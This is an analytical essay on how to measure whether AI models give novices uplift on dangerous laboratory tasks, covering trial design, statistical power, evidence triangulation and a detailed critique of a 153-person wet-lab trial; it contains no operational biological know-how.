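Suppose 100 people each have a 1% chance of completing a harmful task without AI. If AI raises the chance to 41% for five of them and does nothing for the other 95, the average gain is 5 × 40 ÷ 100, or 2 percentage points. The average gain is also 2 points if AI raises everyone's chance from 1% to 3%.

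| | Only five people gain | Everyone gains equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average success without AI | 1% | 1% |
| Average success with AI | 3% | 3% |
| Success with AI among people like the five | 41% | 3% |
| Success with AI among attackers, if half of them are like the five | 21% | 3% |

A trial that recorded only success or failure could not tell the two cases apart, because it would estimate the average effect but not how individual effects are distributed. Yet if capable people are more likely than others to attempt an attack, the first case is seven times as dangerous. *average treatment effect* (2018), a commentary that supports Deaton and Cartwright, makes the general complaint that an average "can obscure as much as it illuminates".

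Genin and Grote describe a study of dermatologists who used AI to diagnose skin cancer, in which an average across all the doctors would hide differences in how the AI affected them. Less experienced doctors benefited significantly and experienced ones only marginally. When experienced doctors were already confident of a diagnosis, the AI made them worse on average, because it tended to mislead them in the rare cases where they changed their minds.

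Supporters of trials have a partial answer. If attackers were a random sample of people like the participants, the average would be exactly what a government needed, since 1,000 attackers would achieve 20 extra successes however the benefit was distributed among them. And if researchers suspect what distinguishes the five who benefit, they can record it before assignment and report those people's results separately. The effect among them is 40 points, which a trial with a few dozen such people would probably detect. Measuring scores instead of only successes also lets researchers compare the best results in each arm as well as the averages. The objection applies fully only when nobody knows in advance who will benefit.

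The same reasoning makes positive and null results unequal. As Cartwright points out, a positive result in an ideal trial proves that the treatment worked for someone, but a null result doesn't prove that it worked for no one. Gains for some people may cancel losses for others. If everyone starts with a 20% chance of success, a chatbot that adds 40 points for five people and misleads another 20, who lose 10 points each, has an average effect of zero. (For very hard tasks this is less of a problem, since people with a 1% chance have almost nothing to lose.)

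A drug that works for only a few patients is usually a disappointment, but a model that helps only a few people misuse it may be enough to cause serious harm. A convincing positive result is strong evidence that a model can help somebody do something dangerous, even if the size of the effect means little outside the trial. Developers more often want to show that a model gives no meaningful help to anyone, and an average effect close to zero is much weaker evidence for that.

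### Problems that arise after assignment

Genin and Grote accept that random assignment is necessary for an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but argue that it isn't sufficient, because much can go wrong afterwards. They reviewed the field when it had only seven completed randomised trials of AI in real clinics. Most of these trials had many patients but few doctors: one had four, three had six and one had eight. If three senior and three junior doctors are split at random into two equal groups, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up together. Any difference between the arms might then reflect the doctors' experience.

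Their remedy is to randomise each doctor-patient pairing, so that every doctor works both with and without AI. Uplift trials cannot easily copy this design, because participants who attempt a task once are better prepared the second time. These trials have to recruit more people instead.

Attempts to create a placebo for AI can also backfire. Wang and colleagues tested software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The control arm received alerts from a sham system that deliberately marked bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall, so that the doctors would not know whether they had real assistance. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared AI with sabotage rather than with no AI, which would exaggerate the benefit. Drug trials have trouble with blinding too. Deaton and Cartwright cite an analysis of a large hormone therapy trial in which nearly half the women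 on hormones were unblinded, compared with only a small percentage of those on placebo.

Even a perfectly blinded trial may measure the wrong outcome. Wang and colleagues counted detected growths as a surrogate for patients' health. The software found more small growths, but doctors disagree about whether finding them prevents cancer, and treatment can do harm. The expert scores in the RAND exercise were also surrogates, because they measured how plausible a plan was rather than the results of an attack. Another problem is that short trials mostly capture the period when users are still learning what the AI does well.

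Genin and Grote conclude that researchers running a trial should be able to explain how AI changed people's decisions, and that statistics alone are not enough to do so. They recommend also watching and interviewing users, as ethnographers do.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

In December 2025, four researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. In this small study, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. The researchers randomly gave five of them ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. Participants worked separately under observation. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

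| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These numbers are compatible with substantial uplift, no uplift or some harm. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one at the first attempt about half the time. The paper is also inconsistent about whether one or two people in the control arm succeeded only at the second attempt. Experts helped participants who got stuck, for example with the wording of another prompt, so the completion rates partly reflect human help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and warn that the task was too easy for the purpose, since people without AI could mostly complete it, which leaves little room for AI to improve on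 their results.

The researchers learned more from watching people, including about problems that a table of successes and failures would not have shown. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found its voice and interruptions distracting and generally went back to text. ChatGPT o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem in the final study, but participants said that its long answers slowed them down.

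Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that uplift studies should be descriptive and should not aim for statistical power. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would divide the task into independent stages, let everyone attempt each stage even after failing an earlier one, and record the number and type of mistakes. These records can suggest safeguards. For example, if novices depend on a model to operate equipment, a developer could make the model refuse to give those instructions. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, supports this approach, arguing that uplift is not a single number, and calls for larger studies that measure more than success or failure.

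The case for richer observation is convincing, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without a statistical comparison. Variation between people is why trials need large arms and a confidence interval. An observer who sees a chatbot give someone a useful instruction can't tell whether that person would have found it online ten minutes later. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently needs a yes-or-no answer from uplift studies, but a developer who has promised to withhold a model above some level of risk does need one.

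Their rule for choosing the size of a study has a similar weakness. They suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be roughly one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs 100 people, which they consider enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if each participant has a 1% chance of success, 100 participants have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 participants, and the study would also need a control arm to show that the AI was responsible.

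Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one or more large, rigorous laboratory studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people and where it misleads them. Researchers would then turn those points into benchmarks that they could run cheaply on later models, instead of repeating human studies that could each take weeks or months. The large human studies would serve much like a reference method, but their authority would come more from a detailed account of how AI helps than from a significant difference between two arms.

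## The case for combining several kinds of evidence

Supporters of a third position would use several methods to judge whether a model is dangerous, rather than relying on any one study. They would choose methods that have different weaknesses, so that an error in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

Much of the argument for combining several kinds of evidence comes from people who run uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from RAND, interviewed 16 of these practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six concerned biology, and seven were at least partly about misuse by an attacker.

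Paskov and colleagues drew nine methodological challenges from the interviews. They regard four as familiar from other fields: finding measures that stand for real behaviour, recruiting the right people, reporting methods fully despite secrecy, and applying a result to later models. Four more have precedents, but the usual remedies fall short. These are deciding what the control arm may use, allowing for differences in skill with AI, keeping the arms separate, and dealing with participants' expectations. The ninth challenge, that a developer can change the model during a study without telling anyone, has little or no precedent.

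No single study can overcome all nine problems, because the remedies conflict. A three-month trial in people's ordinary workplaces resembles real use, but it gives the control arm more chances to use a chatbot. A supervised one-day trial keeps the arms apart but cannot show what a persistent person would achieve in three months. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on "convergent evidence", meaning several studies with complementary designs. Where the question changes faster than anyone can study it, they would add forecasting and scenario analysis. They did not test whether judgements based on mixed evidence are more accurate. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 took part, and only one worked for an AI company.

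Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial with 153 novices, gives trials a little more weight. He wrote for METR in February 2026 that their results may well be "first among equals" but cannot be the sole basis for assessing risk. His trial directly covered only one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work. It also measured the model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although pictures might have helped them work out why an experiment had failed. After a release, outsiders may spend months building tools that make a model more useful than it was in any trial.

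Calling trials "first among equals" leaves open how much more they should count than benchmarks or transcripts. Medicine and philosophy offer several ways to decide.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, use "triangulation" to mean research that compares several approaches whose main sources of bias are unrelated. If the approaches agree, bias is an unlikely explanation for the agreement, because each would have had to reach the same wrong answer for a different reason.

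They set five conditions. Researchers need at least two approaches with unrelated biases, and the approaches must address the same causal question. The comparison must allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed to the cause. Researchers must also name the main biases of each approach and state, where possible, which way each bias would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions.

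A comparison by Ference and colleagues, which Lawlor and colleagues re-examined, shows why duration is on the list. Drug trials, long-term observational studies and studies of people with genes for lower blood pressure all found that lower pressure reduces heart disease, but the trials found the smallest effect and the genetic studies the largest. Duration could explain this pattern, because the trials had followed people for an average of 4.6 years and the observational studies for 13.2, whereas genes act over a lifetime. The known biases could not explain it, because they should have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the observational studies. The trials had correctly measured the effect of a few years of treatment, just as an eight-week trial of a chatbot measures the effect of eight weeks of access.

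Benchmarks and trials seem worth combining because they may err in opposite directions. A high benchmark score probably overstates how much a model would help a novice, whereas a trial may understate it if participants are slow to learn how to use AI. A low benchmark score and a null trial would therefore be more reassuring together than two null trials with the same flaw. If the benchmark score is high and the trial finds little effect, the true effect may lie in between. But that inference depends on knowing which way the trial errs, and Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

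Triangulation requires more than repeating one method. Lawlor and colleagues don't count even several statistical analyses of the same dataset as triangulation, because errors in the data would affect them all. Five benchmarks made up of written questions have a similar limitation, since none of them includes a person who has to act on the answers.

In *Evidence triangulation in health research*, Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) use this as a rule for choosing the next study: researchers should identify the most important weakness of the existing studies and look for a design that does not share it. One useful design is a negative control, a comparison in which the suspected cause could hardly have an effect. To test whether smoking in pregnancy makes children obese, researchers also looked at fathers who smoked. A father's smoking should have little effect in the womb, but it tends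 to go with the same social circumstances as a mother's. If fathers' smoking were linked to obesity in the children as closely as mothers' smoking, those circumstances would probably explain the link.

An uplift trial could borrow the idea by including a task that a chatbot cannot help with, such as a test of manual dexterity. If the AI arm did better on that task too, the researchers would have reason to suspect that its advantage came from discouragement in the control arm, or a chance difference in talent, rather than from useful advice.

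### How access produces its effect

Even when a trial establishes that people with AI succeed more often, it may not reveal why. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that health scientists base causal claims on evidence both that the outcome depends statistically on the cause and that a physical mechanism connects them. In uplift research, comparing the trial's arms provides evidence of the dependence, while evidence of the mechanism comes mostly from chat transcripts, observation and interviews.

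Trial results and transcripts can correct each other. Suppose a trial finds a gain of 10 percentage points, but the transcripts show that the successful participants hardly asked the chatbot about the task. Chance or motivation would then be a plausible explanation. Suppose instead that a trial finds no gain, and the transcripts show that the model kept giving wrong advice at the same step. The null result would be easy to believe, but it might not hold for the next model, which might get that step right.

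Russo and Williamson's thesis is ambiguous because, as Illari points out in *Mechanistic evidence*, "mechanistic evidence" can mean either evidence from a certain type of study or evidence about a mechanism. In the second sense, a trial can also supply some mechanistic evidence, for instance by recording the step at which people in each arm fail. Illari also distinguishes versions of the thesis by which mechanism the evidence must be about and how much evidence researchers need.

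How much evidence of a mechanism is required matters a great deal for policy. Under a strict requirement, a government could not accept a large and repeated effect as causal until someone had explained it, which is too demanding when the effect concerns weapons. Supporters of mixed evidence need only the weaker claim that a known mechanism makes a result more credible and easier to apply to other people and models. Even then, finding the mechanism can be difficult. Righetti's list of unsolved problems in running trials includes how a team should search hundreds of pages for the places where a model gave wrong advice.

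### Staged releases as natural experiments

Companies often release a product in stages, which one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called an underused opportunity. If server capacity or geography determines who gets a model first, early and late users may be similar enough to compare in a natural experiment. This takes little extra work, since the company would have staged the release anyway, and it covers real users instead of volunteers.

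Suppose a company releases a model in one region in March and in another in June. Between February and May, average scores on a routine task rise from 50 to 62 in the first region and from 48 to 52 in the second. If scores in both regions would have risen by the same amount without the model, the effect of access is 12 − 4, or 8 points.

That assumption can fail. Lawlor and colleagues warn that the groups in a natural experiment may differ in ways that affect the outcome, and that researchers may record the outcome less accurately in one group than in the other. People in the second region may also use a rival's chatbot while they wait, which would shrink the difference between the regions. Gutierrez and colleagues write that studies of this general type have less statistical power than ordinary observational analyses of the same sample, and that researchers often learn little from them.

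Natural experiments are hard to use for weapons risks because attacks are so rare that a comparison of two regions would almost certainly record none in either. They are better suited to common outcomes, such as how quickly programmers finish their work.

### An attack as a chain of steps

Most evidence concerns a single task, but governments worry about whole attacks. Analysts can connect the two with a model that breaks an attack into steps and estimates the probability of success at each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

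Suppose a group has a 50% chance of obtaining what it needs, then a 10% chance of producing a weapon, then a 20% chance of delivering it. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If AI doubles the chance of production, the overall chance doubles to 2%. If AI instead raises the chance at every step by half, to 75%, 15% and 30%, the overall chance rises to about 3.4%. A trial of production alone would measure the gain of 5 percentage points at that step but miss most of the increase in overall risk.

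*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that most evaluations test whether models can guide people through laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, told the site that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. The article gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult made the agent but abandoned its original plan for releasing it, which could have killed hundreds. Further trials of laboratory skills would not show whether AI could have made up for that failure.

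A model of this kind also includes factors that experiments cannot measure, such as whether anyone wants to carry out an attack. The evidence on that comes from history. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

Experts have to guess many of the probabilities in these models, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of three steps by a factor of two, the final figure is eight times too high. The model may also leave out a route that an attacker would take. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

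### Ratings of certainty in medicine

Writers of medical guidelines regularly have to judge a mixture of good and bad studies, and many use a system called GRADE. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang et al., 2025) explains part of a simplified version. Reviewers rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies had serious flaws, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, or involved people and outcomes unlike those of interest. They also lower it if they suspect that unwelcome results went unpublished, and they should suspect this when the studies are small and funded by industry. They can raise the rating of well-run non-randomised studies that find a large effect, or an effect that grows with the dose.

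Under these rules, the trial with 153 novices would start with a rating of high. As evidence about attackers, it could drop one level because so few people completed the whole sequence of tasks, and another because the volunteers were not attackers. It would then be rated low, which is where non-randomised studies start.

GRADE therefore keeps the ranking of methods that Cartwright rejects, but only to set a study's initial rating, which can then change. It also makes an exception for harms that almost never occur without the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues cite records of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 in 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Perforations hardly ever happen spontaneously in so short a time, so a control group would add almost nothing, and a well-run study without one can provide high-certainty evidence. A task that novices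 complete only with AI would be similar.

GRADE's two starting levels are for studies of people who receive some intervention, so neither applies to a benchmark. Combining benchmarks with trials requires a more general method.

### A worked example with likelihood ratios

Probability theory provides a way to combine evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. To update a probability, an analyst converts it to odds (the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false), multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability.

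In a hypothetical example, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would substantially help novices with a dangerous task, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. She then considers three pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| High benchmark score | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Null result in a trial | 0.7 | 0.53 | 34% |
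| Transcripts with useful advice | 1.5 | 0.79 | 44% |

She ends at about 44% by treating the transcripts as new information. If they only show what the benchmark had already established, that the model knows the subject, their ratio should be 1 and the answer is about 34%. Each ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted. Lawlor and colleagues make the same requirement when they ask for kinds of evidence whose biases are unrelated.

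The trial's ratio of 0.7 is weak evidence against substantial uplift because the trial had low statistical power. If it had a one-in-three chance of detecting substantial uplift, it would miss it 67% of the time, whereas if there were no uplift, it would correctly find none 95% of the time. The ratio for a null result is therefore 0.67 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.7. With 80% power, the ratio would be 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, and the final probability would be 19%, slightly below the starting point even with the two worrying pieces of evidence included.

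Much of the disagreement with people who want trials to be the reference method therefore disappears when the trials are good. A trial of the right task with high statistical power would dominate this calculation even without special status. It would be a mistake to adopt a rule that lets a small trial, which would not dominate the calculation, override all other evidence.

### Who chooses the weights

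Reasonable people will choose different values for these ratios. Even users of GRADE disagree about much simpler judgements. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that classed a study as being at high risk of bias if it failed on a single item, another that required two failures out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. They suspect that the right threshold will never be settled, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

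A developer can exploit this freedom by choosing which evidence to count. In the worked example, counting only the trial gives a probability of 15%, while counting only the benchmark and the transcripts gives 53%. A developer could also combine many weak but reassuring studies. Five such tests, each with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, would lower the probability from 20% to 3% if an analyst treated them as independent. If all five had the same flaw and amounted to a single test, the correct figure would be 14%.

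This is a serious objection, and it favours having a reference method. If everyone has agreed beforehand that a trial will decide the matter, a developer cannot override alarming trial results by citing many reassuring benchmark scores.

Combining methods can mislead even honest researchers. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, warns that methods may agree because they share a bias, and that a team using several methods may see what it expects or report only the results that match. Agreement is also weaker evidence when studies are imprecise. RAND's confidence interval, for example, was so wide that hardly any plausible result would have contradicted it. Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because an effect may differ between two groups even if neither study is biased. Wolters recommends using studies with adequate statistical power and involving independent investigators.

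Researchers can reduce the remaining discretion by committing to a plan before they see any results. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches, then carry them out and interpret them together. If a developer published such a plan, readers could tell if it later left out a study with unfavourable results.

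Researchers can also commit to predictions before a study starts. Righetti's team recorded forecasts before its trial, and he found them a very useful reference point for interpreting the result. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking experts and decision-makers beforehand how well a study's task represents the real one and what its possible results would imply.

Developers could fix the weights in the same way. For the trial with one-in-three power, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, and a significant gain has a ratio of about 6.7 (0.33 ÷ 0.05). A developer that had written down both numbers in advance could not present a null result as strong reassurance or dismiss a significant gain as a fluke. It could still pick numbers that favour it, so outsiders would need to set or approve them. Outsiders would also have to decide separately how high a probability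 should trigger action.

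## Can a trial detect effects on tasks that few people complete?

Only nine of the 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed all three tasks that made up its main outcome. Four had access to AI and five did not. This is the largest public trial of whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, and its value as evidence depends mostly on how much can be inferred from nine completions.

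### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the two arms worked in separate rooms.

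The control arm could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or send emails. Firewalls blocked AI tools, including the summaries that search engines place above their results. The AI arm had the same access plus the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests, so a small effect cannot be due to filtering.

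After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the "core" tasks, because building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three skills. Participants received objectives but no instructions. They chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff tested the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

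Four people in the control arm later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The main analysis counts everyone who was randomised, including 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

### Planned and unplanned results

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
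| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Planned, main outcome |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | Planned, secondary |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | Planned, secondary |
| Producing the virus | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | Planned, secondary |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | Planned, secondary |
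| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Post hoc (chosen after the results were in) |

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that the data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The cell-growing task came closest to a significant result, with p = 0.059, and whether it reached significance depended on the choice of test. The registration specified a z-test, which relies on an approximation that fails when very few people succeed. When successes turned out to be rare, the researchers switched to Fisher's exact test for every task, before they knew who was in which arm. The switch was sensible for the main outcome, but 95 people succeeded at growing cells, which is plenty for a z-test. The simplest z-test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the same numbers.

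Neither figure deserves much weight. Both come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit and so produce smaller p-values than the usual two-sided tests. The researchers also didn't correct for testing four secondary outcomes, because they held that each task reflects a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125. The result for growing cells is promising, and another trial could confirm or refute it.

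The AI arm also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average (95% interval 1 to 11 days). The researchers had planned this comparison as exploratory. The average counts people who never succeeded as still working when the trial ended, so part of the six-day difference comes from how many people succeeded, not how fast they were.

The apparent gain in producing the virus has a similar complication, because participants could attempt it only after growing cells successfully. Of those who had done so, 14 of 53 (26%) produced the virus with AI and 9 of 42 (21%) without it. About half of the gain therefore came from more people in the AI arm getting as far as trying.

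### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers had planned for far more completions. They assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people in each arm would have given a one-sided test 90% power. Their assumption that 53% of the control arm would succeed at growing cells was nearly right. But they expected 58.5% of the control arm to assemble the DNA, and only 18% did. They expected 42% to produce the virus, and only 12% did.

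Hong and colleagues calculated how much power the trial still had at the 6.6% completion rate they saw in the control arm. They express effects as odds ratios, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise completion to 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.4%. These figures seem too high, because Fisher's exact test is strict when successes are rare. A rough calculation for that test gives about a 25% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.

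A standard formula shows how many people a better trial would need. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436, which is about 317. A slightly more exact version gives 320 per arm, or four times the size of this trial. (With the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, it would be about 250.)

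| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% (the original plan) | 70 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points higher) | 80 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as high) | 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times as high) | 1,640 |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of participants needed, because the formula squares that difference. Detecting a gain in the main outcome of the size that the pooled estimate suggests for a typical task would take more than 3,000 participants.

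Even the figure of 320 depends on an uncertain baseline. Five completions out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Detecting a doubling would take about 750 people per arm if the true rate is 3%, and about 130 if it is 14%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. If two more people had finished in the AI arm and two fewer in the control arm, the risk ratio would have been about 2 instead of 0.79. The summary attributes the low completion rate to participants having to succeed at three tasks in a row, which multiplies the success rates together, but this only partly explains it. Multiplying the control arm's three success rates gives about 1%, but 6.6% completed the sequence, because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed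 at the others. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on which arm a small number of able novices happened to be assigned to.

### How far a null result should move beliefs

Suppose an analyst thinks before the trial that there is a 50% chance that AI doubles the odds of completion and a 50% chance that it has no effect. With 36% power, a null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.67, which lowers the probability of a doubling to about 40%. With 25% power, the probability would fall only to 44%.

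An analyst who knows only that the result was not significant should therefore change her mind very little. But "not significant" covers many possible results, so the actual counts are more informative. If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who finished had about an even chance of being in the AI arm. If AI doubled the completion rate, that chance was about two-thirds. Four of the nine were in the AI arm, and the table shows how likely that count is under different effect sizes.

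| AI multiplies the completion rate by | Chance that exactly 4 of the 9 had AI | A 50% belief in this effect, against no effect, becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 25% | – |
| 1.4 | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 3 | 4% | 14% |

The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a tripling, moderate evidence against a doubling and almost no evidence against a 1.4-fold increase.

The trial is more informative about how many novices can finish at all. Four of the 77 novices with AI finished, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. The trial's plan had assumed 40%, and the forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, had expected 27%. So the trial ruled out the most alarming possibility it was built to detect, that a large share of novices with AI would complete the work in eight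 weeks.

Experts used to disagree about what novices could do without AI. Righetti argues in his essay for METR (2026) that knowing this baseline will make later results easier to interpret, for instance if a future trial finds an uplift of 15 percentage points. A trial of about the same size would have a good chance of detecting an uplift that large.

Public descriptions of the result vary in how well they fit the data. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that AI gave the novices no significant uplift, which is correct but easy to mistake for no uplift. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, even though the interval extends to 2.62. Active Site claims only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which is about right if "large" means a tripling.

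### Counting steps instead of completions

If too few people finish a task, researchers can measure how far everyone got, which lets a smaller trial detect an effect. To detect an odds ratio of 2, a trial needs about 400 people per arm when 6.6% succeed without AI, but only about 130 when half do.

Hong and colleagues registered an intermediate milestone for each task before the trial. A larger share of the AI arm reached the milestone on three of the four tasks that followed the warm-up: 75% against 64% for growing cells, 29% against 24% for assembling DNA and 18% against 9% for measuring RNA. For producing the virus, ten people in each arm reached it. None of these differences was significant.

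An exploratory analysis then split the same four tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached every step except the final step of assembling DNA. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of how far each participant progressed, and estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped.

The AI arm's lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are far from independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four, and the same 153 people attempted all the tasks. The first step of each task was a participant's own report of having started, so if AI merely encouraged a few more people to begin, the AI arm could be ahead at every later step as well.

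The count also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. For one step in producing the virus, they used a lower threshold than the registered milestone for the same measurement. At the registered threshold, the arms were level. The milestone was also an imperfect guide to success, since 14 people in the AI arm passed the final test for that task but only ten reached the milestone. The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had lowered the threshold for final success after the trial.

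A more serious problem is that progress on early steps may not lead to success. In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm did, so a trial that counted requests would have recorded uplift. But they requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The models often suggested the wrong ones, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports frequent bad advice in the trial's transcripts.

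A related weakness of the model of progress is that it assumes AI multiplies the odds of getting past each point in a task by the same factor. In the DNA task, the AI arm led until it fell behind at the last step, which is the one that matters to someone trying to build a virus.

Hong and colleagues reasonably reply that people who get further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish if they have longer. A real attacker would not face an eight-week limit. But this is a prediction about what happens after the trial, and nine completions are too few to test it. To find out whether early progress predicts success, researchers need trials in which many people succeed, which is where they least need a substitute measure. Until somebody runs such a trial, step counts are most useful for showing where people get stuck.

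### Borrowing strength from other tasks

Another remedy is to keep the original outcomes but analyse them together. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks, including the warm-up. The model estimates a skill level for each participant, and a difficulty and an AI effect for each task. It also assumes that the five AI effects are related, so an estimate with little data behind it moves towards the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

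The model's estimated risk ratio for the full core sequence is 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimate is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps.

The raw risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, so pooling reversed the direction of the estimate. The pooled estimate may still be right, because a raw ratio based on nine completions is mostly noise, and it would be odd if AI helped with nearly every component but hindered the whole. But the reversal depends on the assumption that AI has similar effects on different tasks, and the data barely favour that assumption over treating the effects as unrelated. When each model was tested on how well it predicted results not used to fit it, the two scored almost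 the same (−309.0 with the assumption and −310.8 without it, where higher is better).

The pooled estimates were broadly consistent across the several models the researchers tried, but the estimates for individual tasks were not. However, the researchers chose the approach after seeing how few people had finished. Active Site's summary presents the range from 0.69 to 2.4 as its best estimate but omits that the range came from a post hoc model.

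Pooling also did little to rule out large effects. The upper limit for a typical task is 2.62, the same as in the raw interval for the core sequence, and the pooled upper limit for the sequence itself fell only to 2.35. Pooling mostly made it look less likely that AI hindered participants. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the pooled result as "statistically uncertain but directionally consistent", which is fair, although the consistency comes partly from the statistical model. The estimate is most useful for planning. The next team could register the same statistical model in advance, with the 2025 results as its starting point, so readers would know that nobody had picked it to suit the data.

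### Testing for the absence of a large effect

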